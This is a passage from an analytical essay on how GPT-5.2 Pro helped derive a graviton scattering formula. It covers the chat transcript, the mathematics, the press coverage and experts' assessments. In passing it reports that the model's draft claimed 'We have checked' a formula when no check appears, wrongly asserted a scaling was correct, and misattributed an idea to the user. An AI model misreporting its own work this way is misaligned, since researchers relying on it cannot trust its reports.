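The amplitude was now a sum over trees with switches, and the next prompt was "use the matrix tree thm to simplify your expression on Rn", where Rn is the region with one incoming graviton. The model had named the theorem first, 37 pages earlier, when it rewrote its wrong guess as a determinant. Read alone, the prompt could wrongly suggest that a human supplied the technique for which OpenAI praised the model.

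The model also refused to follow the instruction as given, because each switch depends on the whole tree and the ordinary theorem needs fixed weights. The authors kept this objection in a footnote.

The version that worked was the directed matrix-tree theorem, which the model introduced unprompted in its next answer. The theorem applies to dots joined by arrows, each with a weight. One dot is the root. A rooted tree consists of one arrow out of each remaining dot, chosen so that following the arrows always leads to the root. Each tree's weight is the product of its arrows' weights, and the theorem expresses the sum of the weights of all such trees as a determinant.

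Take three dots with dot 3 as the root. Let the arrows from 1 to 2 and from 1 to 3 have weights a and b, and let the arrows from 2 to 1 and from 2 to 3 have weights c and d. The matrix has one row for each dot except the root. On the diagonal goes the total weight of the arrows leaving that dot, and elsewhere go the weights of the arrows between dots, with a minus sign:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
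| **1** | a + b | −a |
| **2** | −c | c + d |

Its determinant is

(a + b)(c + d) − ac = ad + bc + bd

The three terms correspond to the three rooted trees. In the first, 1 points to 2 and 2 points to 3. In the second, 2 points to 1 and 1 points to 3. In the third, both point to 3. The product (a + b)(c + d) lists every way to draw one arrow from dot 1 and one from dot 2. One of these combinations, ac, sends 1 to 2 and 2 back to 1, so it never reaches the root, and the determinant subtracts it.

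In the decay region, only arrows from lower to higher labels remain, so c = 0. No loop can form, so there is nothing to subtract and the determinant is (a + b)d. With the weights from the worked example, a = 1, b = 5 and d = 4, this is 6 × 4 = 24. For more gravitons, every matrix entry below the diagonal is zero, so the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, which are the factors in the graviton formula.

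The model deserves the credit for the directed theorem, but the theorem matters less than OpenAI's praise implies. Once arrows can only go up, the arrow from each dot except the root can be chosen independently, and any set of choices makes a valid tree. Multiplying out brackets then shows that the sum over trees is a product, with no determinant needed. The hard part was finding conditions under which only those trees survive.

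The human prompt still helped. The model's proposed next step was to derive soft theorems from the unsimplified sum, and the prompt returned it to searching for a simpler expression.

### Who found the decay region

The gluon paper had already supplied the condition that one particle comes in and the rest go out. For gravitons, that condition still left a sum over trees, so the graviton paper needed another.

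While explaining why the ordinary theorem failed, the model wrote that it could apply in parts of the region, "special subchambers", where the switches no longer depended on the whole tree. It did not identify one and offered to work on a different determinant instead. The person ignored the offer and asked, "is there any regime where we can further simplify Vbar", such as "a particular ordering of the zbar", meaning the z̃ variables.

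The model found that the sum simplifies when exactly one outgoing z̃ lies on one side of the incoming graviton's z̃ₙ, and called this the "one-outlier" condition. The position of z̃ₙ matters because ordering the outgoing z̃'s alone would not have restricted anything, since gravitons are interchangeable and one can always relabel them in order.

Its proof is short. Give each outgoing graviton a charge

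cᵢ = ωᵢ (z̃ᵢ − z̃ₙ)

The charges add up to zero because z̃ₙ is the weighted average of the outgoing z̃'s. If the outlier is the only graviton above the average, it has the only positive charge. Any group without it then has a negative total, while any group that includes it but not every graviton has a positive total, because the charges left out add up to a negative number. In the worked example, the charges are −2, −1 and +3.

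A line's switch is on when the group on its lower-numbered side has a negative total charge. With a single outlier, this happens exactly when the outlier is on the higher-numbered side. Every surviving line therefore runs from a lower label to a higher one in the direction of the outlier, which gives the arrows in the directed theorem.

The argument would fail with two outliers on each side. If the charges were −4, −1, +2 and +3, the first and third gravitons would have a negative total, but the second and third would have a positive one. The sign would then depend on the particular momenta as well as on which outliers a group contained. The model suggested trying the case of two outliers above the average next, perhaps with a related theorem about forests, but the paper does not pursue this.

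The human contribution was to insist on looking for a smaller region and to point to the right variables. After just under 20 minutes, the model gave a single answer in which it found the condition, proved that it worked and produced the formula for any number of gravitons. Its reply described the condition as the ordering the person had suggested, although the prompt named no particular ordering.

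### From the draft to the paper

In the next message, which began "We have acquired a vast knowledge", the person asked the model to rewrite the whole gluon paper for gravitons. In three follow-up messages, the person supplied an outline, told the model to imitate the gluon paper as closely as possible and asked it to mark uncertain steps in red. After the first draft, the person asked for the argument to go straight to the one-outlier region, with five gravitons as an example. The last prompt was for a section on the two-minus amplitudes and Hodges' determinant. Krys's list also omits this request.

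Much of the second draft survives in the paper Guevara and colleagues published. The general recursion, the definitions of the two vertices, and the argument that leads from the outlier to the product are the same. Some sentences are almost word for word the same. The section on two-minus amplitudes became a shorter appendix. The overlap fits Lupsasca's statement that the later part of the paper stays close to what the model wrote.

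The published paper corrects at least one error in the model's draft, in the prefactor that multiplies the stripped amplitude. Multiplying a particle's λ by a number t and dividing its λ̃ by t leaves its momentum unchanged, but the amplitude must change by a fixed power of t. For a plus-helicity graviton, it must fall by a factor of t⁴. The model had squared the gluon prefactor, which gives t² for each plus graviton, and the delta function for that graviton supplies one more power, for a total of t³. The published version cubes the gluon prefactor instead, which gives the required t⁴. The mistake did not affect the product formula, because the calculation uses a frame where the prefactor equals 1, but the draft wrongly stated that the scaling was right.

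The authors also removed a formula for the next-to-leading term of the soft theorem. The model had marked it in red, as instructed, but had also written in the red text of the first draft that "We have checked" the formula against the recursion. No such check appears in the conversation. The formula looks like the first correction term in the paper's Ward identity, so the authors may have dropped it as redundant rather than wrong.

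The largest addition is a section and an appendix on the Lw(1+∞) symmetry. The finished paper places this material before the recursion, so a symmetry argument for the product formula precedes the model's derivation. The drafts contain nothing on this symmetry beyond the soft theorems. The authors also added a compact four-graviton formula that treats all four gravitons alike, and an explicit solution of the general recursion. In the transcript, the four-graviton amplitude is a longer expression with many sign functions, and the general solution is given only as a recursion. Nothing published shows whether a person or a model made these last two additions.

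### The dates and the missing conversations

Krys dates the conversation to 17 February, and the chat's web address supports this. Its first eight characters appear to be a timestamp, a count of seconds written in base 16, which would put the start of the chat in the early morning of that day, Universal Time. The date printed on every page, 28 February, is when someone made the printout.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
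|---|---|
| 12 February | The gluon paper appears |
| 13 February | OpenAI announces it |
| About 17 February | The published chat begins |
| 28 February | Someone prints the chat |
| 4 March | The graviton paper appears |

These dates are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the chat as the "initial exchange". OpenAI's February post, which already mentioned the extension to gravitons, came out about four days before the chat began. According to a note in the transcript, the chat also branched from an earlier one called "Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH", whose address dates it to about five hours before. Branching in ChatGPT copies a conversation up to some point so that the user can continue it differently. The project folder's address, read the same way, dates the folder to 29 January, two weeks before the gluon paper came out, although someone may have created the folder for another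 purpose and renamed it.

Earlier work on gravity almost certainly existed, but OpenAI has not released it. The humans could have learned from it which prompts to write, and the recursion and soft factor in the second message may have come from it. But the missing ½ suggests that whoever typed that message did not have the finished answer at hand.

As Krys points out, the transcript also omits the reasoning summaries that the chat interface normally displays, leaving only the model's final answers. Half an hour of thinking appears as one line giving its length. The model's report of a numerical check of the five-graviton soft theorem includes no code or numbers. The printout also cuts off long lines of the LaTeX drafts at the right margin.

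The published transcript does not include the later conversation about symmetry, which OpenAI describes only as "further interaction", or any record of how the authors checked the result before 4 March.

The internal model is also absent from the transcript. The first page of the printout names ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and the chat contains a complete derivation of the product formula without help from any other system. This supports Lupsasca's account of the main result but doesn't explain why the paper credits the internal model. Krys supposes that the internal model did much of the work in the last two appendices. That is at most partly right for the recursion appendix, because most of its material is already in the GPT-5.2 Pro drafts. The drafts do not contain the explicit general solution, and its origin remains unknown. The symmetry appendix may have come from the unreleased chat.

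## How the press and online forums covered it

The graviton paper got almost no independent press coverage. Searches of Science, New Scientist, Physics World, Scientific American, Quanta Magazine and the major newspapers in early December 2026 found no report on it, though they could have missed a paywalled article or a passing mention. At least two of these magazines did cover language models in physics. Physics World's *AI agents act as search tool for more efficient collider physics calculations* (Wehlen, 2026) is about language models proposing algorithms that speed up amplitude calculations. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) is about how Sarah Demers, chair of the physics department at Yale, expects language models to help and harm her field.

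### Which outlets covered which paper

The March coverage mostly restated OpenAI's announcement. Hiller (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro Helps Physicists Crack Quantum Gravity Problem*, summarized it for Blockchain News the day it came out. Tech Defused, a technology site, published a similar summary but said the model assisted with parts of the derivation, which is less than OpenAI claimed. Latent Space gave the fullest treatment, covering both papers in a podcast and write-up. Lupsasca is the only physicist it interviewed.

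OpenAI's March post included no comments from outside physicists, so sites that worked from it had none to reprint. The February post on the gluon paper had two, from Arkani-Hamed and Craig, which were widely reprinted. The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering* reprints both at length, and the Indian news site NDTV reprints Craig's. These quotations came from OpenAI's announcement, though someone who read both articles might think that several reporters had consulted outside experts.

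Craig has since become a visiting scientist at OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's November article *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). The article gives no start date, and nothing suggests that he held the position when he praised the gluon paper.

The fuller reporting is about the earlier gluon paper. Science magazine ran an article on that paper and released a video about it on 30 March, almost four weeks after the graviton paper appeared. The Harvard Gazette interviews with Strominger and Lupsasca are also about the gluon paper. Bishop (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.2 Derives New Theoretical Physics Result in Landmark AI Discovery*, wrote about the gluon result for Blockchain News on 3 March and gave that day as the preprint's date, although the preprint had been out since 12 February. The article is easy to mistake for a report on the graviton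 paper because it appeared one day before that paper was announced.

The press treated a later, bigger claim differently. On 25 November a Stanford physicist posted a preprint, written with help from OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to quantize gravity. OpenAI's chief executive and its president both shared it. The next day, in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), a University College London physicist who works on the subject, argued that the paper did not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. By 6 December his objections had reached the general technology press, where Campos Ortiz (2026) made them the headline of *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance*. The graviton paper claimed far less, so critics probably had less to dispute and editors less reason to contact them.

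### Anthropic's account of the gluon paper

Anthropic, whose language model Claude competes with ChatGPT, published the most careful early account of who did what in Field Notes, its roundup of AI in science. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) is dated 1 February, although it discusses OpenAI's post of 13 February. It covers only the gluon paper and quotes no physicists.

Anthropic credits the human authors with choosing the problem, finding the half-collinear regime and checking the answer. It traces the idea of looking there to Witten and to a paper by Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with simplifying the expressions and guessing the general formula, which it calls "pattern recognition over structured symbolic output". Anthropic considers the main result to be that the amplitude is nonzero, and says the paper would have been interesting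 without the simple formula.

As a competitor, Anthropic has a motive to play down the model's part, and its account does strictly limit that part. But Anthropic also calls the result genuinely new and ranks it above a project with its own model, in which Claude carried out calculations under the close supervision of the physicist Matt Schwartz. Its description of who did what matches the gluon paper's, but may still give the model too little credit. If Lupsasca is right that GPT-5.2 Pro found the smaller region where the formula becomes simple, the model helped work out where to look, which Anthropic credits entirely to the humans.

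Anthropic ended by asking how far the method would extend to problems with less algebraic structure. The model did more of the work on the graviton paper than it had the first time, but that doesn't answer the question, because the problem was just as algebraic and came with a solved example.

### Four claims that need correcting

Super Data Science's *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs*, the notes to a podcast about the gluon paper, describes the amplitudes as interactions that textbooks had for decades called impossible. The textbooks are still right about real gluons in our spacetime, because the new amplitudes need a second time dimension or perhaps complex momenta. Tech Defused omitted the same condition when writing about gravitons, saying only that the particles must move in a constrained way relative to one another.

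Two outlets did better. Latent Space says in a footnote that the original claim remains true in ordinary spacetime, though it introduces the point as pedantry. The Quantum Insider mentions complex momenta in its main text but calls the half-collinear configuration "not generic" in ordinary spacetime. That description is too weak, because no real momenta of the required kind exist there.

Hiller's headline about cracking a quantum gravity problem is true only if any calculation involving gravitons counts as a quantum gravity problem. Most readers will think of the famous problem of making general relativity and quantum mechanics consistent, which a tree-level calculation cannot solve. OpenAI itself described the paper more modestly, as a new mathematical result about how particles can interact in quantum gravity.

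Several reports confused the two AI systems behind the gluon paper. NDTV reported in its headline that ChatGPT spent 12 hours reasoning to produce a new formula. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 Pro had already proposed the formula before a second, unreleased system reasoned for 12 hours and proved it. The Quantum Insider describes this correctly in the middle of its article, but in its opening summary and again near the end it credits the proof to the human researchers, who checked it but did not write it.

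Latent Space wrote that ChatGPT produced "110 pages of novel physics" for the graviton paper, but only about fifty of the transcript's 110 pages are derivation. It also wrote that the model used its new techniques flawlessly, which is fair for the directed matrix-tree theorem but not for the model's earlier attempt with the ordinary matrix-tree theorem.

### The Hacker News discussions

Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, discussed both announcements. The February discussion, on gluons, was long and often bad-tempered. The discussion of OpenAI's graviton post drew 17 comments in its first day. Most users write under pseudonyms, so nobody can check their claims of expertise. Their comments show what the public argued about but are little evidence of what physicists think.

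Many people in February took the gluon post for an advertisement. One said they would believe it only when someone other than OpenAI reported it. Another linked to Parke and Taylor's 1986 paper and suggested that it had already solved the problem, and a third concluded that OpenAI was presenting a forty-year-old result as new. That accusation was wrong. As others pointed out, the gluon paper cites Parke and Taylor near the beginning, and their formula is for amplitudes with two minus-helicity gluons rather than one.

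Some users were also suspicious of the author list. Neither paper lists a model as an author, and only Weil is listed on OpenAI's behalf, but users argued over whether software deserves to be an author. One answered that OpenAI was on the paper for marketing. The names are in alphabetical order, but another user took Weil's last place as a hint that the physicists thought little of OpenAI's contribution.

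A better objection was that nobody could see the prompts. One user refused to be convinced without "the chat log leading up to the conjecture and proof". Another said the log might show that the authors already knew a simpler form existed and led the model to it. Someone who identified as an author replied that the team had believed a simple formula should exist but had failed to find one despite significant effort, and that "GPT definitely solved the problem for us". So the authors did expect a simple formula, by analogy with Parke and Taylor's, but the reply didn't reveal their prompts.

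Anthropic's Field Notes gives an example of why the prompts matter. The same issue discusses First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics whose solutions had not been published. OpenAI claimed to have solved six. For one of them, someone had told the model which type of argument to try and which parts would be difficult, which readers could not have known from the finished proof alone.

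The graviton transcript was available in March, but none of the 17 comments discusses its contents, even though several are about how much the person prompting the model must have known. The most persistent sceptic, who claimed to be a language-model researcher, argued that a user must already know what to ask and how to verify the reply, and that the company then picks a rare success to show. Another commenter answered that you don't need to know the answer, only to recognize it when you see it.

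The transcript partly supports both of them. The prompts took expert knowledge, and recognizing a right answer was harder than the reply suggests, since the model's first formula passed the checks it had been given but was wrong. But the person prompting does not seem to have known the final formula. As for picking successes, OpenAI has not published how many other physics problems its researchers tried, so outsiders can't work out a success rate from these two papers.

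The same sceptic thought it "highly likely" that someone had already solved the graviton problem and that the model had absorbed the solution in training. When others asked for the earlier paper, the sceptic replied that OpenAI keeps its training data secret. One of them answered that this wouldn't stop anyone from finding a published result, but nobody in the discussion produced one. A more moderate user called the paper an incremental result based on a very similar problem that the model had been given, which the transcript confirms. The sceptic also made the wider claim that these models had never made a genuinely novel discovery, but by November, as Oppenheim notes, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

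One commenter argued that going from gluons to gravitons is hard because of spin. Two spin-1 particles can combine to a total spin of 0, 1 or 2, while two spin-2 particles have five possible totals, so there should be much more to keep track of. This has little to do with the calculation, because gravitons, like gluons, have only two helicities. The extra difficulty arises because gravitons have no fixed order.

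Self-described physicists disagreed about whether the results mattered. In February, someone who said they had spent their career studying the structure of protons and neutrons could not remember seeing the term "single-minus amplitudes" before, and said they would not have stopped to read the gluon paper. In March, a former theorist called the graviton result remarkable and expected theoretical physics to shift from manual calculation towards checking what AI produces. These reactions are compatible, since a calculation can be impressive for a machine and still interest few physicists.

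Much of the February argument was about what to compare the model with. Some compared it to a calculator used by leading experts. One user compared it to a helicopter that drops a passenger on top of Everest, since nobody would say that the passenger had climbed the mountain. Another asked whether the situation was so different from a graduate student publishing with three famous advisers. Someone else wrote that if a student had done this under the same supervision, we would be calling them the next Einstein. Someone replied that we wouldn't, because physics and mathematics students complete projects like this for their theses all the time.

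## Matt von Hippel's comparison with a student project

Matt von Hippel spent his research career on scattering amplitudes, often working with Lance Dixon, whose 1996 lectures include the standard argument for zero. He is now a freelance writer, as he mentions in *It Got to My Field*, a later post on his blog, 4gravitons. He also helped to mentor one of the authors, Guevara, during Guevara's master's degree. On 13 March 2026, nine days after the graviton paper came out, he published *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like*. The post is about the gluon paper, and he mentions the graviton paper only to note that Lupsasca had posted a transcript for it.

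Von Hippel mainly argues that the AI did roughly what students do on amplitude papers. Researchers in the field look for simple formulas because a good one can lead to better methods, which produce new messy results to simplify. Typically, a senior researcher notices something odd and works out a few cases, which turn out messy, and then a student spends months looking for a neat general formula. These projects are mostly training, though occasionally one produces an idea that others can build on. Guevara had much the same role as the student on the project von Hippel helped with. For the gluon paper, the senior researchers had their messy results and waited until Lupsasca arrived with an AI tool to test.

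Von Hippel then grades the 12-hour run of OpenAI's internal model. He assumes from public descriptions that the model was given the authors' long formulas for three to six gluons and a fairly specific prompt, and that it received no further input.

### Choosing the region

The model had to settle for simplifying the amplitude in a special region of momenta instead of everywhere. Von Hippel wouldn't expect a student to do this alone, because students don't know which partial results are worth publishing and would want an adviser's approval. He would expect it of a language model, because models tend to drift from the original request. A better reason for choosing one region would be that a formula for it often leads to formulas for others. He couldn't tell whether the model had made the choice for that reason, or whether it had made the choice at all.

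Lupsasca has since partly answered this by saying that the team asked the internal model about the region. The choice therefore did not come from the 12-hour run, although GPT-5.2 Pro may have contributed to it.

The better reason was only partly right for gluons. The stripped amplitude stays the same whichever gluon we start the ordering from, so Guevara and colleagues can carry their formula from the region where only gluon 1 is incoming to the regions where only one of the other gluons is. But these regions do not cover all half-collinear momenta. For example, if four gluons have λ̃'s pointing north, east, south and west, every line through the centre that misses them leaves two on each side, so no choice of coordinates makes one gluon incoming and the other three outgoing.

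### Simplifying the formulas

The next task was to simplify the long formulas (29) to (32) in the gluon paper into the shorter (35) to (38). Several people had said that this is easy in Mathematica, a standard program for algebra. Von Hippel agrees, but says it takes more than typing the Simplify command, and that not every senior physicist is comfortable with such work. Most of the authors strike him as "pen-and-paper types". He thinks most students would manage it, perhaps after a couple of weeks of flailing if it was their first attempt. He guesses that the model wrote code for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rather than reasoning through the calculation.

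The four-gluon case shows why Simplify isn't enough. The long formula is

½ ( sg[23] · sg[41] + sg[12] · sg[34] )

and the short one is

¼ ( sg[12] + sg[23] ) ( sg[34] + sg[41] )

Subtracting the short formula from the long one leaves

¼ ( sg[23] − sg[12] ) ( sg[41] − sg[34] )

This difference is nonzero for some choices of signs. But both brackets can be nonzero only if the z̃'s of the three outgoing gluons all lie on the same side of z̃₁, and momentum conservation rules that out because z̃₁ is their weighted average. A program won't discard the difference unless someone supplies the fact about the average or makes the program test every combination of signs that the momenta allow.

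### Guessing the pattern

These are the short formulas:

| Gluons | Stripped amplitude in the special region |
|---|---|
| 3 | ½ ( sg[12] + sg[23] ) |
| 4 | ¼ ( sg[12] + sg[23] ) ( sg[34] + sg[41] ) |
| 5 | ⅛ ( sg[12] + sg[23] ) ( sg[34] + sg[1, 2+3] ) ( sg[45] + sg[51] ) |
| 6 | 1⁄16 ( sg[12] + sg[23] ) ( sg[34] + sg[1, 2+3] ) ( sg[45] + sg[1, 2+3+4] ) ( sg[56] + sg[61] ) |

Von Hippel showed them in his post and asked any non-physicists still reading whether they could guess the general rule.

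The last bracket in each row looks like an exception, but it isn't one. With four gluons, the λ̃'s add up to zero, so [1, 2+3] equals [41]. The same substitution works in the other rows. Every factor then has the form

½ ( sg[m, m+1] + sg[1, 2+…+m] )

with m running from 2 to one less than the number of gluons. This is formula (39), the paper's main result.

Von Hippel calls the guess "pretty easy", as many others had before him. Yet the authors credit this step to GPT-5.2 Pro in their introduction, and Anthropic also singled out the conjecture as what the humans hadn't found on their own. The two views are compatible if the conjecture includes the simplification. Few people could guess the rule from a sum of 32 terms, but it is fairly plain from four short products.

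### Proving it

Von Hippel finds most of the proof not terribly difficult, but he thinks it begins in an interesting way, with ideas from time-ordered perturbation theory. In this old-fashioned method, physicists write a separate term for each possible time order of the interactions, whereas a single Feynman diagram covers all the orders.

Guevara and colleagues use such ideas to handle sums that ought to cancel. The simplest example is

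( a₁/b₂ + a₂/b₁ ) × δ( a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ )

Over a common denominator, the first bracket is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (b₁b₂), and the delta function forces the numerator to be zero. But adding iε to each b reveals a spike where both b's are zero. Its size is proportional to sg(a₁) + sg(a₂), so it is present only if a₁ and a₂ have the same sign.

To extend this to any number of terms, the authors treat the b's as energies and convert them to times. Each factor 1/(b + iε) becomes a switch that is on at some times and off at others, and the sum becomes the rate of change of a product of switches. Adding up the changes over all time leaves only the difference between the product's final and initial values. The spike therefore remains only if all the a's have the same sign.

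According to von Hippel, none of the authors is known for regularly using time-ordered methods, but these methods have come back into use in another part of amplitude research, including in papers by Matthew Schwartz, Strominger's colleague at Harvard. If one of Strominger's students had suggested the idea, von Hippel would have found it "pretty impressive", because it would mean the student was talking to other people in the department and showing initiative. He draws no such conclusion about a model, which did not learn physics from Strominger in particular. Its context called for an amplitudes paper, and it supplied an idea that belonged in a different amplitudes paper.

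Von Hippel does think this could be useful, since specialists often don't know what people in neighbouring areas are doing. His distinction concerns what one can infer from the idea about whoever had it, and doesn't affect how good the proof is.

A reader, Jake Harron, commented that nothing is obscure to a language model. Von Hippel replied that an idea would be obscure to a model if it was uncharacteristic of the kind of text the model was writing, so there may be a tension between bridging fields and giving accurate answers. The graviton paper doesn't test this, because amplitude researchers already used a close relative of the directed matrix-tree theorem it uses.

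It is also unclear whether the internal model came up with the time-ordered idea. The authors use it in the identity above, which they need to derive their recursion, and at the start of the proof, where they interpret the vanishing of one kind of vertex as a causality condition. They credit the model with proving the formula but don't say who found the identity. If they had it before the 12-hour run, the model may have been given the idea at the start.

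### How generous the grade is

Von Hippel concludes that the run reproduced roughly what "an unusually bright student" could contribute in a project lasting several months. He adds that some senior researcher could do the work much faster, maybe even faster than the model, though he isn't sure that any of the authors could. His doubt fits what Strominger told the Harvard Gazette, that he had stalled on the problem. Later in the post, von Hippel calls the same work a "reasonably competent student project", so the comparison is only approximate.

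The comparison may also overstate what the 12-hour run achieved. Von Hippel allows a couple of weeks for the simplification and considers the guess easy, so most of the several months must be for choosing the region and finding the proof. If the prompt specified the region, the comparison depends mainly on the proof, which he mostly doesn't find hard. On the other hand, even a few weeks of a student's work is a lot to do in 12 hours. The humans then spent a week analyzing the solution, checking it by hand and writing the paper, but an adviser would have to check a student's work too.

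Later in the year, von Hippel was still describing AI's results in his old field as "student-level", though this was before an AI completed a nine-loop calculation he had set as a challenge.

### The complaint about disclosure

Von Hippel was annoyed that he had to guess at much of this. His sources were the gluon paper, OpenAI's announcement and a thread by Lupsasca on X, none of which included the prompts or the models' replies. So he couldn't work out how much the humans had contributed, or whether the result showed anything new about how far the technology might go.

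Unlike some commentators, von Hippel doesn't think the authors were being vague on purpose. Theoretical physicists don't normally list who did what or record how they arrived at a result. They tidy the work into a clean argument, especially for prestigious journals, which tend to limit length. He finds this frustrating but acceptable in an average paper, and "entirely inappropriate for a paper showcasing emerging technologies". He argues that, with so much publicity from OpenAI, how the authors reached the formula is much more interesting than the formula itself.

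Von Hippel would have settled for the level of detail in his own last research paper, written with Matthias Wilhelm, which included samples of what their language model received and produced. He isn't asking for the standards of AI research, where authors often remove parts of a system one at a time to see which ones matter. He and Wilhelm had used the model to write and recombine short programs, in search of a better rule for choosing which equations to solve in particle physics calculations. He recounts on 4gravitons that this worked after days of computing, but that they then tried a simpler method with no language model, which found good rules in hours. The gluon paper includes no comparable test of how well ordinary software would have done.

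Lupsasca defended keeping the remarks about AI short on the grounds that the physics should stand on its own. That is a good reason to keep the details out of the paper, but not to withhold them altogether. The authors could have kept the paper short and released the chats separately, as they did for gravitons. Vasily Sotnikov, who commented under the post, shared the concern about transparency and also objected to how the authors had framed the physics.

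A week before, von Hippel had said he suspected that language models would struggle to come up with truly novel ideas, because scientists rarely write down how they get theirs. If he is right, publishing more records like the graviton transcript would help outsiders judge the models and might also help the models improve.

### His five questions

Von Hippel ended with five questions he would ask about the gluon work if he were covering it professionally. For the later graviton paper, the transcript is enough to answer one of these questions fully and another in part.

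Von Hippel wanted to know what prompt the internal model received and how much it did with that prompt. For the graviton paper, OpenAI's transcript includes every message in the published chat with GPT-5.2 Pro, so readers can see what that model added, but it contains nothing about the internal model. For the gluon result, the only account is still Lupsasca's recollection that the team specified the region and withheld the formula.

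He also asked whether the model had succeeded in one shot, with no retries or feedback. The graviton derivation plainly took more than one shot. The number of retries is harder to establish, because a printout of a single branch of the chat can't show answers that the user discarded. The word "regenerate" in its title may come from the user's request to "regenerate the entire paper" for gravitons rather than from a retry.

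The cost of running the model remains unknown for both papers. Neither the transcript nor OpenAI's March announcement gives prices, though the transcript does give thinking times. By August, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI claimed it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical proofs, and it had released a model-written reconstruction of how each was developed. Willison called this "a decent level of transparency" but still wanted to see the prompts. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

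Von Hippel wondered whether the result could simplify calculations people want to do, lead to new recursion relations, or help with soft-collinear effective theory, which physicists use for collisions that produce low-energy or nearly parallel particles. Readers can't tell from the transcript whether the result is useful. A week earlier, he had judged the gluon problem not especially important, as far as he could tell, but a bit more interesting than the minor problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI had recently solved.

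Finally, he asked how easily the authors or other experts could have done the model's part themselves. The transcript shows what the humans contributed, but not what they could have done. OpenAI says the graviton extension would have taken human authors "considerable time", but nobody has tested this by giving the gluon paper to another amplitude researcher and seeing how long the extension takes.

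### What would happen to students

Von Hippel doesn't think professors would replace their students even if OpenAI sold the ability to do a student project in 12 hours. He argues that professors in a theoretical field sometimes take on students to get results, but more often the project exists because a student is interested. The professor wants to educate someone, build up a group or do a fair share of the department's work, and a model serves none of these purposes. He thinks a model is useful to such professors only while AI companies keep approaching them to generate press releases, which he expects to stop once the results become routine.

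This is plausible for problems that matter mainly as training, but less so for the gluon problem. Strominger and his collaborators wanted the formula itself and had been stuck on it for about a year. A professor in their position might well try a model before looking for a student.

Companies and universities have different reasons for taking on junior researchers. At a conference, a reporter from The Information asked the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown about the company's progress towards an automated research intern. Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*). He was talking about research at OpenAI, which sells the model, so his answer doesn't contradict von Hippel's claim about universities. But it suggests that students may lose some opportunities elsewhere.

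Von Hippel worries more about the students themselves, who would be tempted to let the model do their projects if it were cheap enough. A project is meant to give a student an affection for the field and the ability to do more impressive work later, and he says "you can't skip that". If, as he argues, papers leave out how researchers find their ideas, students have to learn it from mentors and from practice, and a student who hands the project to a model misses much of that practice.

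The gluon paper is a good example of what that training is for. Guevara once did the kind of project that von Hippel compares with the model's work, and years later he worked out the long amplitude expression that the models then simplified.

Strominger is more optimistic. He told the Harvard Gazette that he thought he was irreplaceable and that AI would "empower us to do more", provided that scientists retool. That may be true for someone with decades of experience in choosing problems and judging answers. Von Hippel worries about how anyone would gain that experience if models did the projects that students used to learn from.

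## Jakub Krys's assessment and his test of another model

Krys, the former amplitude researcher who listed the prompts in the graviton transcript, was much more impressed than von Hippel. His essay, published in March 2026, is mostly about the gluon paper, which had come out about a month earlier. He noticed the graviton paper as he was finishing the essay and covers it in an addendum. He wrote that he "tried very hard not to be impressed" and failed. He called this his personal "Move 37" moment, after a move that the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match and that experts at first took for a mistake. He had expected results like these to be more than three years away.

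### What he was able to judge

Krys computed amplitudes with two closed loops for particle colliders, including some for a process that produces a Higgs boson and a pair of bottom quarks. *Techniques for high-multiplicity scattering amplitudes and applications to precision collider physics* (2024), his doctoral thesis at Durham University, presents this work. He recalls that he and his co-authors had to consider 2.7 million diagrams for one paper on such amplitudes. He knew more than half of the gluon paper's references, and had used, both in computer code and by hand, the rule that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish.

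So he knew the standard argument well and what it takes to shorten a very long expression. But he had not worked with Klein signature or specialized in gravity. He estimates that he understands about 90% of the gluon paper and "maybe ~30%" of the graviton paper.

These limits matter because Krys argues that people should not make confident claims about results outside their own field. For that reason, he declined to judge reports that AI had solved one of Erdős's problems. By the same rule, his opinion of the gluon paper should count for more than his opinion of the graviton paper, but some of his strongest praise is for the graviton paper.

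### His verdict on the gluon paper

Krys credits people with finding the loophole in the textbook argument. The mathematics takes only a few steps, but someone had to look for a hole in a proof that everyone used. He writes that he never looked for one because he had no reason to question the result.

Krys thinks the AI's work becomes impressive at the next stage, where GPT-5.2 Pro helped the authors find the region with one incoming gluon, simplified the amplitudes there and guessed the general formula. He calls the skill this took doctoral-level rather than superhuman, and says it covers a large part of what a doctoral student does all day. He adds that this work alone would not be enough to claim "novel results in theoretical physics".

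Krys had no record of the gluon chats, so he had to guess how much the authors helped. He suspected that they had said little more than "look for a special region", because the prompts in the graviton transcript are short. But the graviton chat began with a finished gluon paper to imitate, and the gluon work had no such example, so the short graviton prompts are weak evidence of how much the authors helped with the gluon work.

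Krys was most impressed by the proof. He says there is "no chance" he could have found it without guidance, and puts his odds below 5%. He thinks finding it would probably take a team of very experienced researchers, because it combines facts from so many areas of the field. He admits that he doesn't fully follow the part where Guevara and colleagues show that one kind of vertex, V, vanishes.

V is simpler than it looks in the paper. It is a product of factors, one for each place where the row of outgoing gluons can be split in two. A factor is nonzero only if z̃ jumps in one direction at the split while the average z̃ changes in the opposite direction between the two sides. If any factor is zero, V is zero.

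For example, three gluons could have equal ω's and z̃ values of 1, 0 and 5. At the first split, z̃ falls from 1 to 0, but the average rises from 1 before the split to 2.5 after it, so the switch is on. At the second, z̃ rises from 0 to 5 and the average rises from 0.5 to 5, so the switch is off and V vanishes.

To see that this always happens, write m for the weighted average of the whole row. For each split, let D be the sum of ω(z̃ − m) over the gluons to its left. Rearranging the sum gives

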